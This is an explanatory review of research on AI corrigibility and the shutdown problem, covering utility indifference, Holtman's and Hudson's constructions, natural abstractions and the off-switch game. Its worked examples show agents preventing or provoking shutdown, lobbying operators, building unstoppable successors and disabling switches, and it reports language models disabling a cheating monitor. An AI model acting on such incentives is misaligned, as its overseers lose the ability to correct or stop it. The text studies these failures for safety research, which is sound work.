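# Corrigibility as a natural concept and its compatibility with expected utility maximisation

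## Corrigibility, expected utility and natural abstractions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against their ability to do so. The term entered the technical literature through *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. They asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system with no incentive to resist correction of its goals. They expected programmers to get complicated goals wrong at the first attempt. Programmers can stop ordinary software and change it. But a system that plans well enough to foresee a change to its goal has a reason to prevent it, because a future version with another goal would serve the present goal badly. This holds even when the system knows that its programmers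 meant to give it the other goal.

That problem has led to two questions. One is whether an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, can be corrigible at all. The other is whether corrigibility is a simple, natural concept that a very different mind would also form, and whether anyone could get such a mind to act on it.

Whether corrigibility is a natural concept is linked to whether it is compatible with expected utility maximisation. If corrigibility has a simple mathematical form, writing it down requires specifying what the agent values, and a utility function is the standard way to do that. A proof that no utility function of a certain kind produces corrigible behaviour therefore also rules out one candidate for the simple form. Anyone who thinks the concept is simple also has to explain what a corrigible agent's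 preferences are about.

### What a corrigible agent does

Soares and colleagues set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself and builds new systems, which means that any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

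Obeying a shutdown button is only a small part of corrigibility. An agent could halt whenever its programmers press the button and still talk them out of pressing it, or hand its work to a helper that has no button.

The mathematical treatment reduces the problem to a shutdown button. The agent's utility function should give it reason to shut down when the button is pressed, but no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal task. The button is a simplified model, not a proposed design for a superhuman machine. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and an agent that fails at it is unlikely to do better at subtler forms.

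Soares and colleagues reject the obvious patch of adding penalties to the utility function for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. An agent penalised for deception still gains if its programmers come to believe something false about its goals, so it has an incentive to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues wanted a design that never gives the agent an incentive to mislead its programmers in the first place.

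Later writers have used "corrigibility" in senses that range from narrow to very broad. In the narrow sense, it means accepting correction and shutdown without preventing, provoking or manipulating them, and keeping the means of correction working. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses a narrow definition in which the agent does not resist when authorised parties try to alter the goals and constraints it started with. Narrow definitions also differ in their details. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on provoking a shutdown because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe.

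In the broad sense, corrigibility is a general disposition to help the principal (the person or group whose corrections the AI should accept) stay informed, in control and able to fix the AI's mistakes. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its builders see it, as incomplete, possibly flawed in ways it cannot detect, and under the control of outsiders who want to fix those flaws. If such an agent calculated that some drastic action had enormous value, it would distrust the calculation and check it with its programmers before acting.

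Suppose an agent notices an error in its own forecasts that nobody has asked about and that doesn't weaken any safety measure. An agent that is corrigible in the broad sense reports the error, while one that is corrigible only in the narrow sense may carry on until someone intervenes. Researchers disagree about which version to aim for. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues for reducing the concept to a bare minimum and solving that. It contrasts this approach with a series of essays by Max Harms, who catalogues the many properties of a corrigible agent and wants corrigibility to be the only goal that builders give a potentially superintelligent AI.

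### Expected utility and its outcomes

The case for treating advanced agents as maximisers of expected utility rests on a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem has four axioms and concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
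- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number *u*(*x*) to every outcome *x* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the larger expected value, Σ *p*(*x*)·*u*(*x*). Its preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

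Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines what he calls a surprisingly simple argument that sufficiently capable systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Arguments of this kind hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, because a clever trader could lead it round in circles and take a little money each time. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a counterexample from finance in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of two companies, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one share for the other depends on which traders grew rich along the way. Nobody can pump money out of an ideal market, yet no utility function over its total holdings describes its choices. So an agent that cannot be exploited need not maximise expected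 utility unless we also assume that its preferences do not depend on how it reached its current state.

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, and this matters a great deal for corrigibility. An outcome could be a final state of the world or a history, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions that led there. Suppose two histories leave the world in the same state, but in one the operators consider a shutdown and decide against it, while in the other they decide against it because the agent lied to them. A utility function over final states has to give both the same value. A utility function over histories can rank the honest history higher, and an agent that maximises it still satisfies all four axioms. Holtman points out that the 2015 paper already used histories, since its utility function takes the agent's entire run as input. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*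 treats preferences purely over future states as fundamentally at odds with being able to turn the AI off at will.

### The shutdown example

Thorstad, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, explains the difficulty using an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to press it. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, however either comes about. The agent's choice then changes only the probability that the button is pressed.

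| The agent's choice | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
| Prevent pressing | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |
| Press the button | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |

The agent prevents the button from being pressed because its expected utility is 10 − 8*p*, where *p* is the probability of a press, so a smaller *p* is better. It needs no fear of shutdown or separate drive to survive. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the 2015 results in general also follow directly from expected utility maximisation and involve no esoteric ideas about agents.

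The size of the gap between 10 and 2 matters only when prevention uses up resources. If those resources are worth *c* whatever happens next, the agent still chooses prevention as long as 9.2 − *c* is more than 6, which means *c* is less than 3.2. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that when shutdown is worth too little, the agent will use up resources to make a press less likely.

Raising the value of shutdown does not remove the problem. At a value of 12, expected utility becomes 10 + 2*p*, and the three choices are worth 11, 10.2 and 11.8, so the agent presses its own button. If it cannot reach the button, it has a reason to alarm its operators until they press it, possibly by doing damage. The agent is indifferent to being shut down only when shutdown is worth exactly 10. Utility indifference is an adjustment that maintains this balance automatically, but Soares and colleagues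 show that it leaves the agent unwilling to give up any utility to keep its successors shutdownable.

Holtman simulated the same effect in a toy car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, after which it loses 2 for each one. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth time step. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. If one act of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent gives up 2 and gains 10 (before discounting), because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. In Holtman's runs, the agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press. The lobbying stopped when he raised the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2, and at 2.5 the agent lobbied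 for an earlier press. The agent obeyed the button whenever the press came, so it would have passed a test that checked only for obedience.

How far this generalises depends on what the agent values. *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from the view that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes. Thorstad is more cautious, arguing that an agent may have many goals at once and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. The example makes the strong assumption that the agent has no preference about how the button stays unpressed. If tampering itself reduced the agent's utility by more than 3.2, the agent would leave the button alone and still maximise expected utility. Tampering would then have to be defined so that a capable agent could not find a way around the definition, and this difficulty is the objection that Soares and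 colleagues raised against penalties. A simple and robust concept of corrigibility would help with this.

### Natural abstractions

Whether such a concept exists depends partly on where concepts come from. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes his natural abstraction hypothesis as three claims: the physical world lends itself to certain abstractions that many different kinds of mind will converge on; human concepts are mostly among these abstractions; and the abstractions consist mainly of information that stays relevant at a distance, while most of the detail of any small region is lost before it reaches anywhere else.

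Wentworth points out that a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. He also considers how babies learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice in the presence of an apple soon uses the word correctly. There are so many ways to sort possible images into apples and non-apples that, by Wentworth's rough count, brute-force learning would take about two to the power of a million examples. The baby must therefore have picked out likely categories before it heard the word. If those categories come from the structure of the world, an AI that learns from the same world may arrive at much the same ones.

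Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ)·*P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
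- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to recover Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent once the temperature is known (mediation). Measuring either chunk reveals the temperature (redundancy). In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of remaining uncertainty. How well the conditions hold also depends on how the system is divided into parts. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, which give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

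Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing his, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read from either part alone, so it belongs to what the two parts have in common. Everything they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of *X*₁ as his latent, or that of *X*₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be recovered from each part separately, which is the redundancy condition.

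This guarantee holds only if the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and for many systems no natural latent exists. The theorem is also about translation between two models and doesn't establish which concepts a mind will adopt. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that a predictor with limited capacity would benefit from storing a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains the correlations between the parts.

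Their examples are physical or statistical, and it isn't obvious how corrigibility would fit. The parts could be separate occasions on which a principal corrects an agent, and the latent could be the agent's disposition to accept correction. Mediation is plausible here. Redundancy is more doubtful, at least if the parts consist of outward behaviour. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that acts as its programmers wish only until it is powerful enough to escape correction. Its early record would match that of a corrigible agent, so no early occasion would reveal the disposition. Using the agent's internal states as the parts might work better, but someone would have to show that it does.

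### Having a concept and being moved by it

Discussions of natural abstraction and corrigibility tend to conflate three claims: that an AI has the concept of corrigibility, that the concept is simple in the AI's ontology (the set of concepts it uses to represent the world), and that the concept motivates the AI's actions. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

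Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, shows how an AI could have a concept that is not simple in its own ontology. He tries to identify his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, and guesses that Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in concepts alien to ours. In the extreme version, human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, so corrigibility is unavailable too unless it is natural enough to be an exception. Wentworth thinks a milder version is more realistic, in which a faithful translation exists but is so long that builders would need great precision to instil it. Such an AI could work out what its operators mean by the concept, but the concept would still be a poor target for training. Wentworth gives about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

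A reply beneath the essay gives a reason to doubt that corrigibility is simple. The commenter expects an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, because that concept depends only on the environment. A concept like "easy to understand" also depends on the mind that uses it, and an AI with nothing corresponding to effort may lack it. The commenter counts corrigibility among these reflective concepts. If that is right, the success of natural latents with gases and dice is little evidence about corrigibility. Arbital raises the opposite hope, that corrigibility has a compact core that aliens would also arrive at if they set out to build a corrigible AI.

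An AI could have the concept of corrigibility without being motivated to be corrigible. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one utility function and learns that its programmers intended another. The agent understands their intention but has an incentive to frustrate it, and understanding it better would only make the agent more effective at doing so. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay makes a similar point about human values. A system that predicts people will probably represent what they value, because that is an efficient way to predict them, but the commenter sees little reason for those representations to shape the system's own goals in a way we would like. The reply about reflective concepts also expresses doubt that present training methods can point an AI at an intended goal, even when its ontology contains a reasonably short version of that goal. If Anyone Builds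 It's *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* calls corrigibility "anti-natural", arguing that it runs counter to the machinery of powerful general intelligence. That could be true even if every capable mind had the concept of corrigibility and found it simple.

An agent can also accept shutdown reliably without having any concept of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues remark that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to stop when someone presses a button. Such an agent is safe to switch off because it cannot think of ways to interfere with the button, and that protection disappears once an agent is capable enough to consider its options.

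## Two attempts to make a maximiser accept shutdown

Researchers have tried two ways of removing an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button while keeping the agent an expected utility maximiser. Utility indifference compensates the agent for shutting down, so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. The other makes the agent uncertain about what its principal wants, so that a press gives it useful evidence about this.

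### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in a 2010 technical report. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, study a version of it in their 2015 corrigibility paper, using a model with three steps. The agent takes an action *a*₁, makes an observation *o* that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes an action *a*₂, which may be to shut down.

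The programmers write two utility functions. *U*ₙ describes the normal task, and they don't fully trust it because it is a first attempt at stating their goals. *U*ₛ rewards a proper shutdown. The agent maximises a combination of the two:

- If nobody presses the button, *U* = *U*ₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂).
- If somebody does, *U* = *U*ₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁).

The correction term is *f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]. It adds the utility the agent expects without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so the press and no-press branches have the same expected utility after any first action.

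In the shutdown example, the correction adds 8 to the value of the shutdown branch, raising it from 2 to 10. Leaving the button alone, preventing a press and pressing the button are then all worth 10. If tampering reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, preventing a press and pressing the button are each worth 9.9, so the agent leaves the button alone.

A fixed bonus of 8 would stop working if, for example, the agent won a lottery that raised the value of continued operation to 30. Shutdown would still be worth only 10, so the agent would again have a reason to prevent it. This is why *f* depends on what the agent has done, and why a model with more steps needs a separate correction for every partial history.

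Because *f* does not depend on *a*₂, it cannot change which final action is best after a press, so the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues also prove that the agent will not give up any *U*ₙ to change the probability of a press. Until it observes the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises *U*ₙ and is certain that nobody will press. This behaviour is good for the normal task, but it also causes the design's faults.

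### Broken buttons and disobedient machines

Suppose the button is broken and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. Leaving it broken is worth 10 and repairing it is worth 9.9, because the agent expects the same value with or without a press and so gains nothing from a button that works. The small loss of utility that deterred tampering with the button now deters repairing it. The agent therefore isn't corrigible even in the narrow sense.

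The same thing happens when the agent builds other machines. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose that leaving this feature out raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 10.001, but lowers the value of a shutdown from 2 to −1,000 because the machines would keep running. The correction then grows from 8 to 1,010.001, so the agent expects 10.001 whether or not the button is pressed, and it leaves the feature out. The proof shows that the agent would do the same for any gain in *U*ₙ, however small, and any loss in *U*ₛ, however large.

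The design therefore fails the requirement that the agent build only successors that obey shutdown commands. This is hard to fix because the requirement conflicts with another, that the agent should otherwise maximise *U*ₙ. An agent that acts exactly like a *U*ₙ maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed can't also spend resources on something that doesn't increase *U*ₙ. Somebody has to decide how much the agent should spend on staying correctable, because without a limit it might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with successors, but Soares and colleagues report that it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

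### Distorted bets

Their version also distorts how the agent treats gambles. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *U*ₙ given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 when the arm presses the button. With the arm, the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

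However small the chance of winning, an agent could bet everything on an unlikely outcome and arrange its own shutdown in every other case. If it cannot reach its button, it could commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it. If the programmers tend to press the button when the agent receives what *U*ₙ counts as very good news, the agent also has a reason to change the programmers. The design thus gives the agent reasons both to cause and to prevent a press, which the correction was supposed to remove.

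Soares and colleagues trace the distortion to the conditional expectation in *f*, which treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. In the coin example, this could mean giving the agent the utility it would have received on the same toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails that is 0, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching. This works only if the toss is held fixed. If the agent instead received the average over both sides of the coin, which is 5, the arm would be worth 7.5 and the agent would still build it.

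*Human Control* (2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, which also removes the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction. Unlike the 2015 version, it gives the agent a reason to be ready to follow the instruction and to avoid building incorrigible subagents. But *Human Control* concludes that no algorithm proposed by then met all the 2015 paper's criteria.

### Compensation at the moment of the press

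Holtman had claimed in 2019 to meet them all. He changed both the correction and the model of the agent. In the 2015 model, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else might change it. Because the agent has the usual incentive to resist a change of goal, it protects that function, including the part that governs its behaviour after the shutdown button is pressed. Holtman attributes part of the 2015 negative result to the older model.

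In Holtman's construction, the agent gets a normal reward at each step until the shutdown button is pressed, and a shutdown reward from then on. At the moment of the press it also gets a one-time reward, *f* = *V*ₙ(*x*) − *V*ₛ(*x*). Here *x* is the state of the world at that moment, *V*ₙ(*x*) is what the agent could have got from then on under the normal reward, and *V*ₛ(*x*) is what it can get under the shutdown reward. In his simulated car factory, an agent with this one-time reward never lobbied, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

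Holtman's correction depends on the state at the moment of the press, so it does not make up for a bet the agent has already lost. He tested this with a gamble in which the agent makes either 20 cars or none in one step, instead of the usual 10, and a free mechanical arm presses the button if it loses. An agent with a correction modelled on the 2015 paper gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. With Holtman's correction, the agent refused at 40 per cent, was indifferent at 50 and gambled at 60. It judged the odds correctly but ignored the arm, which he counts as a failure of the requirement not to cause a press.

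His central proof shows that before the press the agent chooses the same actions as an agent that has only the normal reward, and after it the same actions as an agent that has only the shutdown reward. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The agent always chooses an action that leaves its reward function intact, and so would an agent with only one of the two rewards.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent has.
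- The physics of the world does not depend on it either.

The other requirements rest on simulations, engineering and informal argument. The designers must make pressing or disabling the button use up resources, to stop the agent from doing either. In Holtman's simulation, the agent left the button alone when tampering reduced its car production by 1 per cent, was indifferent when tampering had no effect, and tampered when this raised production by 1 per cent. He suggests a control centre that regularly sends the agent a cryptographically signed permission to continue. A missing message would count as a button press, so the agent would have to forge the signature or attack the centre to avoid being stopped. This may be good security, but it only makes tampering harder, and a capable agent might still manage it.

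The compensating reward alone doesn't solve the repair problem either. Holtman simulated a process that would destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars, which it needs only after the shutdown button is pressed. The agent could have stopped the process by building one fewer petrol car, but it did not. He therefore changed the normal reward to subtract 10,000 in any state where an agent pursuing the shutdown reward could not earn at least 5. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car and protected its equipment. The penalty resolves the conflict between staying correctable and pursuing the normal task by changing the normal task, and the designers have to choose the threshold.

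The penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. It stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that would ignore a stop signal, because petrol cars count against the agent after the stop button is pressed. If the second line makes only engines, its output doesn't count, and the agent has no reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their subagents anyway, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but a subagent that its creator can redirect won't necessarily obey the principal.

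The assumption that the agent preserves its reward function can fail too. In one of Holtman's scenarios, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it took just over 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But a large penalty gives an attacker leverage, because the agent would hand over two cars to avoid even an unlikely threat to its reward function. Such a penalty could also lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites.

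While writing the proof, Holtman discovered another fault, which arises if physical processes can respond to the agent's reward function. The compensating reward subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown reward function would get. The real agent can therefore increase its compensation by building a device that detects such an agent and sabotages that agent's production. The device never activates, because the real agent has the combined reward function, but it lowers the subtracted value, so the real agent gains from a button press and lobbies for an early one. Holtman removes the fault by calculating both values for hypothetical agents that look physically identical to the real one. The revised proof needs only the assumption about preserving the reward function.

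Holtman's work shows that an expected utility maximiser can foresee a shutdown, accept it and have no general incentive to change its timing, at least in worlds that meet his assumptions. The drawback is that the agent ignores a correction it knows is coming. In one simulation, it stopped work one step before the button was pressed to improve its petrol-car line, and it never used the improvement.

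### Goals that accept updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first released in 2025, also makes the agent indifferent to correction, but by a different method. The designers let the agent refuse any update to its goal without losing anything, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent updates in other ways. They then change its reward so that it prefers not to refuse.

The new reward for an action is its long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action and cares only about the immediate reward. In the shutdown example, leaving the button alone and refusing shutdown is worth 10 under the original goal, and tampering with the button lowers this by 0.1 to 9.9. After the transformation, leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown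 is worth 10 + δ, while tampering and accepting is worth 9.9 + δ. Refusing earns no bonus, so the agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown.

Hudson proves that this transformation produces a corrigible goal from any original goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Corrigible here means that the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates through the designated channels had no effect on its goal. Until the first update request, the agent also performs as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. This second result assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

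The transformation doesn't need a term that exactly balances two branches, and the bonus δ can be any positive number. It still relies on tampering lowering the agent's expected utility, since the agent may block updates in any way that doesn't. The reward also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken update channel, because a working one doesn't advance the original goal. For subagents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating an agent that is not corrigible, set larger than any possible gain from doing so. The penalty applies to a list of actions known in advance, and a capable agent may find one that the list omits. The unpenalised option to refuse is also a risk, because an agent that has learned the original goal instead of the transformed one will use it.

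In a small grid world, Hudson tested whether agents heading for a target would disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually did both. Agents with ordinary rewards, with extra rewards for updates or with hard-coded acceptance almost never did. Another experiment gave three language models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 per cent of cases. This fell to 1 per cent when the prompt described the transformed goal, although the models still cheated about as often. The result is evidence that models can follow a description of the goal, but it doesn't show that training would instil the goal, because these models had only been told about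 it.

### The off-switch game

Indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown but doesn't give it a reason to want shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to provide one. Their robot wants whatever is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The model is a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human and a robot pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the robot learns about it from her behaviour.

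The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the action is worth +4 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which value is correct and never makes a mistake.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +4 | If the action is worth −5 | Expected value |
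|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting is best by 2.0, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value for a rational decision-maker. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since it would lose the chance to do something useful.

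The robot must treat the button press as evidence of what the human wants. If it assumes she presses the button at random, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. This approach improves on indifference because an indifferent agent has no use for a working button. In our example, the robot would lose 2.0 if the human could not stop it, so it would give up as much as 2.0 to repair a broken button. *Human Control* reports that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets all the criteria of the 2015 paper in some toy problems.

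The human does not have to be perfect either. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whichever choice is right. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.96, which is still far better than acting at once. The robot would stop waiting only if her error rate rose above about 45 per cent.

### Fully updated deference

Once the robot learns that the action is worth +4, acting and waiting for a faultless human are both worth 4, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 3.6, so the robot loses 0.4 by deferring and has a reason to disable the switch. This is called the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned enough.

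Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off in a more general form. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what the robot learns from her, and the second is the loss from random interference. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. Any remaining chance that she overrules a good plan then makes Δ negative.

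"The Off-Switch Game" regards resisting shutdown as sensible in some cases where the agent's judgement is more reliable than the human's. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that compares its judgement with its operators' could treat them like the toddler whenever it is confident enough.

Later papers relax the assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) weakens the positive result further. If the human and the AI each see only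 part of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to disable its switch even though the human is perfectly rational. She may have to decide without knowing something the AI knows, so her choice no longer reliably indicates what is good for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so the designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing which plan to propose, and this loss grows with the number of options.

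### Errors the agent does not suspect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her. In 10 per cent of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

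A robot with the sign error considers the risky action better for either value of θ. It assumes that the human nearly always recommends the best action, so when she recommends the safe one, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Her advice can change its estimate of θ but not its decision. In the 5 per cent of cases where θ is 1 and the error is present, she loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to her expected result. She can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever she does.

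Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several remedies:

- With the button alone, the faulty robot ignores the instruction to shut down, because it still expects a large reward from carrying on.
- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Her expected result rises to 0.9.
- If the robot can take a route on which the button does not work, the faulty robot takes it, and the expected result is negative again.
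- A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the ones without the error, so the human gains nothing.
- A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the robot a trifle. It fails if avoiding the button gains the robot a trifle, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts.

These examples are constructed, and Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50. They show that deference can fail completely after one wrong sign, but not how often this would happen. The earlier theorems do not help here because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence, whereas a robot whose reward function is wrong can keep learning for ever without getting closer to the truth.

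Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the off-switch game appeared. They describe an agent that maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain how to achieve it. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers gave it the wrong goal and it has no doubts about that goal.

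### How long deference lasts

A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that a real agent would never become fully certain about anything as complicated as human values, and that deference may last as long as the uncertainty does. The example partly supports this reply. Let *q* be the robot's confidence that the action is worth +4, and suppose the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Waiting is better than acting as long as the expected harm she prevents, (1 − *q*) × 0.9 × 5, exceeds the expected benefit she blocks, *q* × 0.1 × 4. The robot therefore acts without her only when *q* is above about 92 per cent. If she errs one time in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. If the possible harm is 500 instead of 5, the threshold is about 99.9 per cent even when she errs one time in ten. So an agent that understands how much damage it could do will defer for a long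 time.

A defender could add that an agent can stop deferring without harm if it has learned the right values. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know a fact about the world that the agent doesn't, and that an agent aware of this possibility still has a reason to consult her.

The reply has a gap, though, because uncertainty makes the robot defer only if asking the human is the best way to reduce that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has no other source of information about the objective. If there were one, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. For the robot that is only 60 per cent confident and faces a human who errs one time in ten, waiting for her is worth 1.96. If it could investigate without any loss and learn the answer reliably, bypassing her would be worth 2.4. It would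 disable its switch while still very uncertain, and the better it was at investigating, the sooner it would do so.

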